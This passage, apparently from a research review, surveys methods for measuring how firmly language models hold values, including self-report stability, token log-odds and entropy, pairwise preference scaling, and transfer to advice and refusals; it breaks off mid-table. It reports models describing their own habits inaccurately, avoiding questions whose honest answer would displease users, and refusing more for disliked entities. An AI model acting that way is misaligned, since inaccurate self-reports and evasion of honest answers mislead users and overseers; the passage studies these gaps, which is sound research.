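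For each model, Taubenfeld and colleagues plotted its rating of each statement against how often its advice supported that statement. If models act most on what they endorse most, the slope should be positive. The slopes were inconsistent, and several were negative, meaning that stronger agreement went with less supportive advice. The researchers interpret the negative slopes as a sign that ratings don't predict advice, not as evidence of a stable reverse relationship.

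This counts against the intensity claim, at least for social advice. It doesn't test the moderation claim, because the analysis uses how strongly a model agreed with each statement, not how consistently it gave that rating. A model could still act on the ratings it repeats under every wording and ignore the others, and a plot of all 155 statements together wouldn't show the difference.

Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence on stability in *AGENTHABIT*, although it concerns working habits, not values. They ran models as agents on 86 everyday tasks, three times each, and classified the models' behaviour on 23 habits, such as whether they ask the user questions or search the web. They then asked 14 of the models, ten times per habit, to pick the description that best fitted their typical behaviour, varying the order of the options. The table shows how often models chose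 some of the most popular descriptions and how often their behaviour matched them.

| Description the models chose | Share of answers (%) | Observed frequency (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tailors the answer to facts about the user | 100.0 | 95.9 |
| Explains when requirements conflict and offers an alternative | 100.0 | 42.8 |
| Qualifies its conclusions | 100.0 | 31.3 |
| Supplies a complete, usable product | 97.9 | 57.0 |
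| Admits its mistake when correcting work | 96.4 | 22.9 |
| Asks the user questions both before and after its first answer | 91.4 | 15.9 |
| Explains its reasoning thoroughly | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| Gives detailed step-by-step instructions | 42.1 | 43.3 |

All 14 models chose the top three descriptions all ten times, but their conduct matched one of these descriptions 96% of the time and another 31% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash both always described themselves as qualifying their conclusions, but Claude Opus 5 did so about 74% of the time and Gemini 3.7 Flash about 9%.

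A model that does something 60% of the time can fairly call it typical every time a researcher asks, so some gap between the two columns is unsurprising. On a stricter comparison, the behaviour a model named most often was also the one it showed most often for 50.9% of the habits, compared with 33.3% if the models had answered at random. All 14 models most often said that they admit their mistakes, but this was the most common behaviour for only one. Song and colleagues suggest that some answers may reflect norms for a good assistant.

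The models' habits were consistent enough to describe. When the researchers profiled each model on half the tasks and looked for the closest profile from the other half, it belonged to the same model 90% of the time. But the self-descriptions contained little information specific to each model. They named the most common behaviour of the other 13 models 48.7% of the time, almost as often as they named the model's own.

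Stability may still partly predict behavior. Song and colleagues did not correlate the share of answers with the observed frequency, but across all 23 habits the correlation is about 0.48. It falls to 0.39 without the habit of tailoring answers to the user. Some of the correlation may also come from the number of options per question, which ranged from three to five, because fewer options tend to raise both percentages.

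The share of answers also does not measure the stability of any one model. If half the models always chose a description and the other half never did, its share would be 50% even though every model was consistent. So the correlation is only weak evidence that models more often show the habits they consistently report. A direct test would calculate the stability index separately for each model and habit, which is possible with ten answers to each question.

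Running the same test on principles with Gu and colleagues' ten paraphrases would give a biased result if it used their deviation score. Suppose a model's choices follow a principle in six out of ten concrete cases. If the model endorsed the principle in all ten paraphrases, the deviation is 0.4. If it endorsed the principle in only five, the deviation is 0.1. The stable statement gets the worse score even though the behaviour is identical, so a fair test has to check whether stability predicts the behaviour itself, not the gap between statement and behaviour.

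Yes-or-no questions also can't separate how stable an answer is from how extreme it is. Repeated ratings on a longer scale can partly do so, since a model may give a moderate rating every time. Contreras collected thirty such ratings for each item but measured behaviour on only five broad tendencies, too few to show whether a model acts more consistently on its more stable answers.

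## Token probability and entropy as measures of certainty

A model that gives the same answer ten times in a row may have assigned it a probability of 0.9 or 0.999. A researcher can't distinguish these from ten repetitions, but one with access to the model's output probabilities can read the probability from a single pass through the network. Token probability is therefore the most direct machine measure of certainty, and it gives a separate figure for each value. The figure needs several corrections, though, and even then it may not predict what the model does.

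### From a forced choice to log-odds

The researcher first turns the value into a choice between two labelled options. A prompt might describe a friend who wants an opinion of his dull novel, and offer "A: tell him it is dull" (honesty) and "B: praise it" (kindness). *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) uses single-token labels and ends the prompt with a fixed phrase such as "Final answer:", so that the next token is the model's choice.

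The network gives each label a raw score, u_A and u_B. The logarithm of the odds between them, or *log-odds*, is

ln(p_A / p_B) = (u_A − u_B) / τ

At a temperature τ of 1, the log-odds equal the difference between the two scores. Zero means indifference, and each extra unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Differences near certainty are easier to see in log-odds than in probabilities. For example, an increase in probability from 0.95 to 0.99 raises the log-odds from 2.9 to 4.6.

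Many models also favour an option because of its label or its place in the list, which is called *position bias*. To remove it, the researcher asks again with the options swapped. Suppose that the log-odds of A over B are 3.94 when honesty is option A, and −1.94 when honesty is option B. If position adds the same amount both times, half the difference cancels it:

Δz = ½ [Δu − Δu_swapped] = ½ [3.94 − (−1.94)] = 2.94

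*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) uses this correction. In the example, the correction gives honesty a probability of 0.95. The position bias is half the sum of the two readings, or 1.00.

Suppose that a second wording of the same question gives log-odds of 1.41 and 0.59 for A over B in the two option orders. Both are positive, so the model favours whichever option comes first. Half the difference between them is only 0.41, which corresponds to a probability of 0.60 for honesty.

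### Entropy within and between wordings

The model's average probability of choosing honesty is (0.95 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.775. *Entropy* expresses the uncertainty in bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For two options it runs from 0 bits, when one answer is certain, to 1 bit, when the two are equally likely.

| | Probability of honesty | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| First wording | 0.95 | 0.29 |
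| Second wording | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Both wordings pooled | 0.775 | 0.77 |

The entropies of the two wordings average 0.63 bits. The remaining 0.14 bits of the pooled entropy come from disagreement between the wordings. If both wordings had given a probability of 0.775, the pooled entropy would still be 0.77 bits, but none of it would come from disagreement.

The 0.63 bits could reflect a conflict between honesty and kindness, much like ambivalence in a person, or a failure to understand the question. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) points out that high entropy doesn't distinguish an ambiguous task from a confused model. The 0.14 bits suggest that the model's position depends on phrasing, unless the second wording changed something relevant, such as how much the friend had staked on the novel. In people, stability over time predicted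 behaviour better than low ambivalence did, so the 0.14 bits may be the more useful predictor of what the model does.

### Certainty about moral choices

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) separated the two components in 28 models. The team wrote 687 scenarios with an obvious answer, such as whether to slow down for a pedestrian, and 680 dilemmas, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother die. They made six versions of each, using three question formats and two orders of the options. Because several companies didn't release token probabilities, the researchers sampled five or ten replies to each version and estimated the probabilities from those.

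Most models chose the commonsense action in the obvious cases and were uncertain in the dilemmas. Six small models were also uncertain in the obvious cases, but for different reasons. The three from OpenAI answered each version of a question confidently, but changed their answers with the format or the order of the options. The three from Google and BigScience were consistent across versions but uncertain in all of them. A single entropy figure would not have distinguished these two groups.

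A few larger models, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, had clear preferences even in the dilemmas. Their total entropy averaged about 0.7 bits, which corresponds to roughly an 80–20 split. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences gave the models these leanings.

Some of the measured uncertainty came from the scoring. When a model gave no valid answer to a version, the researchers recorded a probability of 0.5, so a firm refusal to choose was scored the same as indifference. Small samples also distort the figures. If the true probability is 0.60, entropy estimated from five replies averages 0.80 bits instead of the true 0.97. Most of that shortfall is then counted as disagreement between versions, even if the model treats them all alike.

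Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2025), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, read probabilities directly from 32 open models given dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. They generated 1,000 scenarios for each of nine dimensions, such as young against old or more lives against fewer. They split the entropy in the same way, but across scenarios rather than wordings. In their study, a large between-scenario component means that the choice depends on who is in the road, which does not indicate a weak value.

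Confidence varied more between models than between dimensions. Most Gemma models were confident throughout, and most Llama models were less confident. People strongly prefer to save more lives but are divided on whether the car should swerve or stay on course, whereas most models were about equally confident on both. This is a problem for the moderation claim, because if a model is about equally certain of all its values, its certainty can't indicate which ones it will act on.

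### Token probabilities as utilities

Economists often describe choice with a *random utility* model, in which each option has a fixed utility and the chooser adds a random shock to each, then picks the option with the highest total. Buchanan and Foster prove that sampling a token is exactly this process if the shocks follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve. The model's raw token scores act as the utilities, and the temperature sets the size of the shocks. Researchers can read these utilities directly from an open model, whereas economists have to infer people's utilities from their choices.

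The proof works for any set of scores, including scores that reflect only the order of the options, so Buchanan and Foster checked whether the scores behave as preferences should. They offered twelve models pairs of investments, each described by its expected return and risk, and rated the choices on six requirements, where 1 is perfect.

| Requirement | Range of scores |
|---|---|
| Completeness: the model answers with one of the labels offered | 0.758–1.000 |
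| Reflexivity: two identical options get equal probability | 0.000–0.836 |
| Monotonicity: an option with higher return and lower risk is more probable | 1.000 |
| Transitivity: if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C | 0.857–1.000 |
| Continuity: as one option gradually improves, the model passes through indifference | 1.000 |
| Independence: adding a clearly worse third option leaves the odds between the first two unchanged | 0.122–0.920 |

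The models ranked investments coherently, but the strength of their preferences was much less stable. Gemma 4 had the lowest independence score, 0.122. For a single comparison, this means an irrelevant third option shifted the log-odds by about 2.7, enough to change a probability of 0.60 to 0.96 or 0.09. This instability directly affects certainty, which depends on the strength of a preference rather than its ranking. The same caution applies to preference scores fitted to many choices.

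Position bias had little effect where preferences were strong. Buchanan and Foster counted how often a model picked the same position after the options were swapped, which means that position had decided the choice. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one investment was better on both return and risk, but it happened in 14% of comparisons that traded one against the other and in 42% of those between options of equal estimated utility. A researcher can therefore trust which option a model prefers in its firmest answers, even without swapping the options.

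Probabilities are hard to compare between models. Buchanan and Foster estimated how much the log-odds of a choice change with each unit of utility, and got 1.48 for Gemma 4 and 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B. If two investments differed by two units, or roughly two percentage points of return, Gemma 4 would choose the better one with a probability of 0.95 and Llama with a probability of 0.52. The two models may only differ in how they spread their scores, so the gap doesn't show that Gemma has a stronger preference for money.

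*From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), which studied choices between brands of nappies, treats token probabilities as a revealed preference because they come from what a model does when it has to choose. But a forced choice about a value is better treated as a stated value, because the model has only answered a question and may behave differently when, for example, it reviews a real user's novel.

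### Verbal and internal confidence

Researchers can also ask a model how confident it is. If its answers matched its token probabilities, researchers could use such answers to measure certainty in models whose probabilities are unavailable. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 30 open models on eight tasks with fixed answer options. The models rated their confidence from 0 to 10, and the researchers compared each rating with the probability of the chosen answer. Across individual questions, the correlation averaged only 0.135.

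Averaging within each combination of task, model and prompt gave a much higher correlation, 0.48, mostly because models trained to follow instructions had higher confidence on both measures than models with pretraining alone. The correlation was −0.005 among instruction-trained models and 0.26 among pretrained-only models. Instruction-trained models often give probabilities near 1 and ratings near the top of the scale, which leaves little variation in either measure to correlate.

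*Oops, Wait* (2026) reports far better agreement in three reasoning models, with correlations from 0.86 to 0.99. Its internal measure was the probability of words that tend to accompany correct reasoning, minus the probability of words that tend to accompany mistakes. But the rank correlation was perfect in two of the three models, which suggests that the comparison used only a few averages. As Zhang and colleagues' results show, averages can agree well when individual answers do not.

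These studies used questions with correct answers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) asks models how likely their answer is "to be correct", on a scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". A value, such as a preference for honesty over kindness, can't be checked against a correct answer, so it isn't clear what a confidence rating would refer to. A model might rate how sure it is of its own view, or how many people would agree.

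Moral examples in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) suggest that the ratings can carry almost no information. In trolley problems, where diverting a runaway trolley saves some people but kills others, the model gave a confidence of 8 both when it decided to divert the trolley and when it replied, in several cases, that there is no one right answer. On this evidence, verbal confidence is a poor substitute for token probability when the question is about values.

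### What disturbs the measure

Training can change how concentrated a model's probabilities are without changing which options it prefers. Buchanan and Foster showed this by training three copies of Llama 3.1 8B towards the same attitude to risk, but with target log-odds in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4. The copies reproduced the ratio almost exactly. A preference with log-odds of 1 in the first copy should therefore have log-odds of about 4 in the third, which raises the probability of the preferred option from 0.73 to about 0.98. A psychologist would call the third copy more certain, although the researchers gave it no new reason to favour that option.

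Ordinary instruction training sharpens some answers more than others. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) used questions from a US census survey to compare models before and after such training, and found that entropy varied much more from question to question afterwards. Entropy can only measure attitude strength if it varies between questions, but some of this variation may reflect which topics the training covered.

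A second problem is that the most likely first token may not match the full reply. *Look at the Text* (2024) gives an example from Llama 2 7B in which the most likely label differs from the option the model chooses in its written reply. *My Answer is C* (2024) reports the same mismatch on opinion-survey questions. Putting a fixed phrase before the answer reduces the problem by forcing a label, but the model might have answered differently if it had written freely.

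Token probability and entropy are harder to interpret when a model reasons before answering. Suppose a model's reasoning favours honesty in 70% of samples and kindness in the rest, and the model then writes the matching label with a probability of 0.99. The entropy of that last token is only 0.08 bits, but the entropy of the label across whole replies is 0.89 bits, because nearly all the uncertainty lies in which line of reasoning the model produces. A researcher who measures only the final token will conclude that the model holds almost every value firmly.

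Reasoning also changes the choice itself. When Buchanan and Foster had four small models write an explanation before choosing, the log-odds became more sensitive to utility in all four. Position bias also grew. In Llama 3.1 8B it rose from 0.17 to 2.63, which raises the probability of picking the first of two equally good investments from 0.54 to 0.93. The main results come from models answering without reasoning, and may not carry over to current models that reason by default.

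For reasoning models, and for closed models whose token probabilities are unavailable, researchers have to sample complete replies and count the answers. They can group free-text replies by meaning and calculate the entropy over the groups, as Zhang and colleagues did with five replies per question on two open-ended tasks. Buchanan and Foster put each question to the Claude and GPT models between 20 and 50 times.

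Sampling is least informative about the firmest values. If a model gives an answer with probability 0.99, twenty sampled replies will all agree 82% of the time. If the probability is 0.999, they will all agree 98% of the time. Twenty replies therefore usually can't distinguish the two probabilities, although their log-odds are 4.6 and 6.9.

### Does lower entropy predict matching action?

No published study appears to have used a separate task to test whether a model acts more reliably on the values it states with lower entropy. The closest studies link confidence to behaviour within one task, or use questions of fact.

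*Your AI, Not Your View* (2025) calculated entropy for investment decisions. Entropy was very low for DeepSeek-V3, which had strong preferences between investment strategies, and high for GPT-4.1, whose preferences were weak. When the prompt supplied evidence against the preference, DeepSeek's entropy rose sharply and GPT-4.1's fell. So entropy follows the strength of a preference, but the study measured both from the same decision.

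*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found that, on factual questions, models with lower stated confidence were more likely to follow misleading information. *The Value Axis* (2026) found a pattern in the activations of Qwen3-8B that tracks the model's confidence in solving a problem, and it links low confidence to changing approach. The paper uses "value" to mean expected success, not a moral value. Both findings make it plausible that certainty affects behaviour, but they concern factual questions and problem-solving, so they may not extend to moral values such as honesty.

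In a direct test, firmness would overlap with extremity, as it does when answer stability is measured with yes-or-no questions. If p is the probability of choosing honesty, the stated value can be written as S = 2p − 1, which ranges from −1 to +1. Kwon and colleagues define confidence, C, as (2p − 1)², which is S². The interaction S × C is then S³, so the moderation claim predicts only that behaviour responds more steeply to S near the extremes than in the middle. The way the researcher scores behaviour could also produce this pattern.

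Longer rating scales help here too, but swapping options doesn't correct for a general bias toward a token such as "4", so the researcher would also need to reverse the scale. C could also be measured by how much the probability varies between wordings, because two values with the same average probability can vary by different amounts.

The deviation score that Gu and colleagues used would bias such a test, as it would a test of answer stability. Their second measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises firm statements even more. Suppose a model's choices follow a principle 60% of the time. If the model endorses the principle in 95% of paraphrases, the divergence is 0.56. If it does so in 25%, the divergence is 0.27, although both rates are 35 percentage points from the 60% seen in its choices. By this measure GPT-4.1 averaged 0.70 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 0.42, even though their average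 gaps in percentage points were almost equal. Gu and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4.1's greater sensitivity to context, but it could also arise if GPT-4.1 stated its principles more uniformly.

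## Choice experiments: how strongly models prefer, and what happens when they may decline

A token probability describes a single choice. To compare sixteen values, or hundreds of outcomes, researchers ask a model to choose between pairs of them and fit one scale to all its answers. Distances on this scale are another possible measure of attitude strength. But most of these experiments force the model to choose one option, and the results can change a great deal when it is allowed to answer "equal" or "it depends".

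### From pairs to a scale

The *Bradley–Terry model* gives each option a score, β, and assumes that the probability of choosing option i over option j depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β_i − β_j)))

The gap between two options' scores equals the log-odds of choosing one over the other. Suppose a language model picks honesty over kindness in 75 of 100 trials (odds of 3 to 1) and kindness over tradition in 60 of 100 (odds of 1.5 to 1). The log-odds are 1.10 and 0.41, so if tradition scores 0, kindness scores 0.41 and honesty about 1.5. These scores predict odds of 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 to 1 for honesty over tradition, so the model should pick honesty about 82 times in 100. If it picked honesty only 60 times, no scores could reproduce all three results, and the software would return the closest fit.

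Many studies multiply these scores by about 174 and report them as Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. An option rated 200 points higher than another is chosen 76% of the time, and one rated 600 points higher is chosen 97%.

A *Thurstone model* gives each option a normal distribution instead of a single score, with mean μ and variance σ²:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model chooses x 84% of the time. If each variance is 2, it chooses x 69% of the time. The means are closer to intensity and the variances to firmness, so a test of the moderation claim could use the variance to measure C.

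Preference strength is the average distance between the fitted probabilities and 0.5. In the Bradley–Terry example, the three distances are 0.25, 0.10 and 0.32, so the strength is 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 0.5. To measure coherence, researchers count *intransitive cycles*, such as choosing honesty over kindness, kindness over tradition, and tradition over honesty. Random answers produce a cycle in a quarter of all triplets of values.

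Coherence depends partly on strength. A model that followed the example scale exactly, but answered each question only once, would produce a cycle 16% of the time. Doubling every score would cut this to 6% without changing the ranking. When a study finds that both strength and coherence rise, the rise in coherence may largely result from the rise in strength.

### Stronger preferences in larger models

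Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted a Thurstone model to the choices of 23 language models among 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. They asked each question with the options in both orders, usually ten times. Larger models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A), with cycles in fewer than 1% of triplets for the largest. The fitted scores also predicted choices not used in the fitting more accurately for larger models. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the scores changed little when the researchers translated the questions or placed them after long passages about software.

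These are stated preferences, because the model only says which outcome it would like. Mazeika and colleagues came closer to measuring behaviour by asking open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time. But the fire is hypothetical, and the measure counts only how often models named that option, so it doesn't show whether they follow their strong preferences more reliably than their weak ones.

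Some choices depended on the order of the options. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o picked whichever came first. It consistently chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the model expresses indifference by always picking the first option. Averaging the answers over both orders turns these choices into an even split. This fits Buchanan and Foster's finding that position mostly decides choices between options of similar value.

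### Choosing a task and then doing it

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, required 20 models to carry out the tasks they chose, because a model that merely says it would like something, such as a kayak, never has to use it. In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same job, such as sorting 20 words or 40. In another, they chose which of two questions to answer, and in a third, which of two professional tasks to begin. The researchers stopped the professional tasks after 300 tokens, but the models couldn't know this when they chose.

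Models were more inclined to pick the shorter version of a task when it was tedious, like sorting words, than when it was creative, like inventing metaphors. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. When a model itself labelled a question this way, the question's rating fell by an average of 310 Elo points, which means it would be chosen only about 14% of the time over an otherwise identical question. A model could rate honesty six out of six and still avoid these questions, but Wang and colleagues didn't measure stated values, so they couldn't test for a mismatch.

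More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. For the questions, a standard index of capability correlated at 0.51 with preference strength and at −0.67 with the frequency of cycles. For the professional tasks, it correlated at 0.55 with preference strength. The evidence on cycles is weaker for the professional tasks, because position bias can also create cycles, and Llama 3.3 70B favoured the task presented first by odds of about 257 to 1. Excluding models with a strong position bias, the correlation between capability and cycles was −0.60 for the questions and −0.25 for the professional tasks, and the latter could easily be chance.

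These correlations compare models with one another, so they don't show that any one model acts most reliably on its strongest preferences. Training that only sharpened a model's probabilities would raise its measured strength. Wang and colleagues also calculated strength from the same choices they counted as behaviour. To test whether strength predicts behaviour, a researcher would need to measure strength on one set of tasks and behaviour on another, or look at a different kind of behaviour, such as advice or effort.

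### Comparing fitted preferences with self-reports

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, compared models' stated preferences with their decisions in four medical diagnosis tasks. Each model estimated the probability that a patient had an illness. Separately, it diagnosed the patient as ill or well, or deferred the decision. The researchers then calculated which penalties for false alarms, missed illnesses and deferrals would best explain the model's decisions, and asked the model what penalties it would use.

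Leaving deferral aside, a model that rates a missed illness as ten times as bad as a false alarm should diagnose illness whenever the probability exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. If it switches from "well" to "ill" at 25%, its decisions imply a ratio of only 3. The models often reported a higher ratio than their decisions implied. The table shows how often each set of penalties matched the model's decision.

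| Model | Self-reported costs | Costs fitted to decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% |

The fitted costs have an advantage because the researchers chose them to explain these same decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time in some tasks, a pattern that a very low cost of deferral easily reproduces. Even so, the self-reports describe the models' behavior poorly, matching only 24% to 58% of decisions. Asking for the costs of a specific case made little difference, as those answers matched 28% to 60% of decisions.

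Stated preferences predicted behaviour better in *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), which gave 13 models pairs of tables that disagreed about a fact and attributed each table to a different source. It compared the models' answers with their direct judgments of which source was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the judgments and answers favoured the same source, and in 38 they favoured different ones. When they agreed, the preference was usually stronger in the judgments, so a strong stated preference could go with a weak effect on behaviour. Credibility also differs from most values because a model can learn which sources tend to be right.

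### Risk attitudes across tasks

A preference fitted to one task is more useful if it holds in others. In Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, six models and 100 people flew a simulated drone, triaged patients and managed investments. They rated the danger in each situation from 0 to 100, and the researchers sorted their decisions into five levels, from cautious to bold. The researchers used the ratings and decisions to estimate risk attitude (how bold the decisions were across all levels of perceived danger) and risk sensitivity (how sharply decisions changed as perceived danger rose).

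Five of the six models kept the same order from most cautious to boldest in all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks. Risk sensitivity did not carry over in the same way, so a model that reacted sharply to danger in one task might react weakly in another.

Grok 4 also made the least consistent decisions within tasks. At similar levels of perceived danger, it made its most common decision 80% of the time on average, compared with 88% to nearly 100% for the other models. This fits the human research on stability, but the evidence comes from one model. Part of Grok 4's reversal could also come from the scoring, because the drone score was based on the moves models made in flight, whereas in the other tasks they gave an explicit triage level or investment. The perfect agreement among the other five models is weaker evidence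 because Sun and colleagues excluded Grok 4 after seeing the results.

### When the model may decline

A forced choice records an answer even when the model has no clear preference. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) distinguishes indifference from conflict, in which a decision matters a great deal but neither side clearly wins. Forced comparisons record both as decisive judgments. On a Bradley–Terry scale, either may appear as a probability near 0.5 or as a firmer preference that the model would not have volunteered.

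Mazeika and colleagues inferred from forced choices that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), asked the same model to compare lives from the same 11 countries on two rating scales. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no midpoint, but chose "no preference" in every comparison when a five-point scale included that option.

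The preference may have been so weak that it appeared only when GPT-4o was forced to choose, or training may have taught the model to avoid ranking lives when it has an alternative. The second explanation is plausible because a neutral option does not always remove a bias. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between people or stereotypes without enough information to justify a choice, such as whether a school should hire Mary or James. When they added a neutral option, models chose a person or stereotype less often, but their remaining choices were still heavily skewed.

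In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested how neutral answers affect the match between stated and enacted values in 24 models. They used sixteen values from AI developers' published principles, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity. For the stated ranking, each model compared every pair of values in the abstract. For the enacted ranking, it chose between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas, many of which cast it as an AI system facing a high-stakes decision. Each choice counted as a win for all the values behind the chosen action and a loss for those behind the other.

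In some conditions, the models could also answer "equal" or "depends". The researchers dropped these answers before ranking the values, then correlated the two rankings.

| Stated questions | Dilemmas | Correlation between rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced | Generally higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
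| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

Mahajan and colleagues conclude that the neutral option removes weak comparisons from the stated ranking and leaves the strong ones. They also tried putting a model's own stated ranking into its instructions, but this did not reliably improve agreement.

### Does the filter isolate strong values?

The rise from 0.2 to 0.7 comes closer to supporting the moderation claim than any other result in these choice experiments. If models decline mainly when a preference is weak, the comparisons they don't decline reflect firm preferences, and those comparisons predicted behaviour better.

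The rise probably came partly from the neutral option removing or changing answers that consistently favoured one value, which seem to have predicted choices in the dilemmas poorly. Removing position bias is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because the researchers asked about each pair in both orders, so that bias would largely cancel out in the forced ranking.

The experiment shows that a new measure of S predicts B better than the old one, but it doesn't estimate b3, the coefficient that the moderation claim depends on. The questions may also have differed in more than whether they offered a neutral option. The original protocol included wordings such as which value is "more important to uphold", while the new questions asked which should take priority when the two conflict. That is almost the same choice a model faces in a dilemma. If the forced condition kept the original wordings,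 some of the improvement could come from the closer match between the new questions and the dilemmas, as in the human studies.

Dropping answers also changes which values each value is compared with. Mahajan and colleagues ranked each stated value by the share of its decisive comparisons that it won. Suppose privacy wins all three of its decisive comparisons, each against a value that the model rates low, while truthfulness wins 20 of 24 against values that the model rates higher. Privacy would rank above truthfulness, with 100% compared to 83%. A Bradley–Terry fit would reduce this problem because it adjusts for the strength of the values on the other side of each comparison.

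Another difficulty is that some models gave few decisive answers. Neutral answers made up between 48% and 100% of the stated answers, depending on the model. Each model answered 1,200 stated questions, covering sixteen values in two orders and five wordings. A model that answered neutrally 95% of the time would give 60 decisive answers, an average of seven or eight per value. The researchers would still include that model, because they excluded only those with more than 99% neutral answers.

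Each model's correlation compares only sixteen values, however many answers the model gives. A correlation of 0.2 is therefore compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6, and one of 0.7 with anything from about 0.3 to 0.9. Chance is a less likely explanation for the improvement because it appears across many models, although models with similar values are not independent tests. Agreement also rose with capability when only the stated questions allowed neutral answers. Across 16 models, the rank correlation between agreement and capability was 0.58, while the ordinary correlation was 0.42 and not statistically significant.

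Agreement fell sharply in the third condition, which allowed models to decline in the dilemmas. This is harder to reconcile with the idea that declining filters out weak preferences, because the firmest decisions should then remain and agreement should hold steady or rise. One explanation is that too few decisions remained to rank the values. With sixteen values, two unrelated rankings will often have a correlation as low as −0.3 by chance, so the negative correlations need not mean that models act against their values. Another is that a model chooses in a dilemma when the details make the answer clear, for instance because one action would clearly lead to deaths, whatever general priority it has stated.

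Declining may also reflect the situation more than the strength of a preference. The models in Yamin and colleagues' study deferred less often when the prompt included an explicit probability of illness, even when that probability was the model's own earlier estimate. A "depends" may likewise mean that the model needs more information, and it could still act consistently once it has it.

Models can show the same preferences when offered a neutral option, if researchers keep the answers that Mahajan and colleagues dropped. *Whose Facts Win?* repeated its experiment with "can't be answered" as a third option. Four models gave that option an average probability of 40% to 56%, but the researchers still compared the probabilities of the other two answers on every question. Eleven of the 13 models ranked the types of source in the same order as under forced choice. The experiment was about facts,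 but the same method would work for values in any model whose token probabilities are available.

A direct test of whether firmness moderates the link between stated values and choices would keep every comparison. A researcher would ask each stated question twice in otherwise identical wording, once as a forced choice and once with neutral answers allowed, and use the second answer only to label the pair as firm or not firm. If firmness does moderate the link, the forced answers should predict choices in the dilemmas better for the firm pairs.

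The test would also need to compare pairs with similar log-odds in the forced question, to keep firmness separate from extremity. The model answers published by Mahajan and colleagues may be enough for a first version of the comparison, but they include only one deterministic answer per prompt, so the log-odds would have to come from new runs.

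## Transfer experiments: do consistent preferences shape advice, refusals and effort?

A model that reliably chooses one outcome over another may still do nothing to bring it about. Transfer experiments measure a model's preferences, then test whether they affect its behavior in other conversations, where nobody asks about them. The preferences were highly consistent in every case, but so far they have predicted a model's advice very well, its refusals fairly well and the quality of its work hardly at all.

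### One set of preferences, four kinds of behaviour

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured the preferences of five leading models among 72 entities that could receive donations (*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*). Each model, identified only by a letter from A to E, chose between every possible pair five times, and the researchers calculated Elo ratings from the choices. Each model also ranked 36 of the entities directly. The rank correlation between the two orderings was 0.91 to 0.92 in all five models.

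In separate queries, a user asked which of two entities to donate to. The models' recommendations closely matched their preferences, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When the user instead asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 entities, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

The advice about pairs therefore matched the models' pairwise preferences at least as well as the models' direct rankings did. Because the agreement is so close, asking which entity to support may be little more than another way of asking which one the model prefers. To reduce refusals, Slama and colleagues also acknowledged in the prompt that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to consult their own preferences.

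To get these answers, the researchers had made the models begin each reply with a statement of compliance. They then removed this requirement and repeated each request until the model answered, up to 100 times. All five models needed more attempts for entities they liked less, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. Models C, D and E also gave different reasons for refusing to advise. For the entities they liked most, they called the donation a personal decision in 96–99% of refusals. For the entities they liked least, they gave this reason in 51–61% of refusals and said they had to stay neutral in another 27–30%.

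Refusals are a more demanding test than advice, because a model that refuses isn't answering the question used to measure its preference. But a link between preferences and refusals may not mean that the preferences caused the refusals. If training made the models cautious about controversial entities, that caution might explain both the low rankings and the refusals.

The researchers also tested whether models perform better for entities they prefer. They used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and told the models that correct answers would help the user win money to donate to a named entity. The table shows the correlations between preference and accuracy, and between dislike of an entity and refusals to answer.

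| Model | Preference and accuracy | Dislike and refusals |
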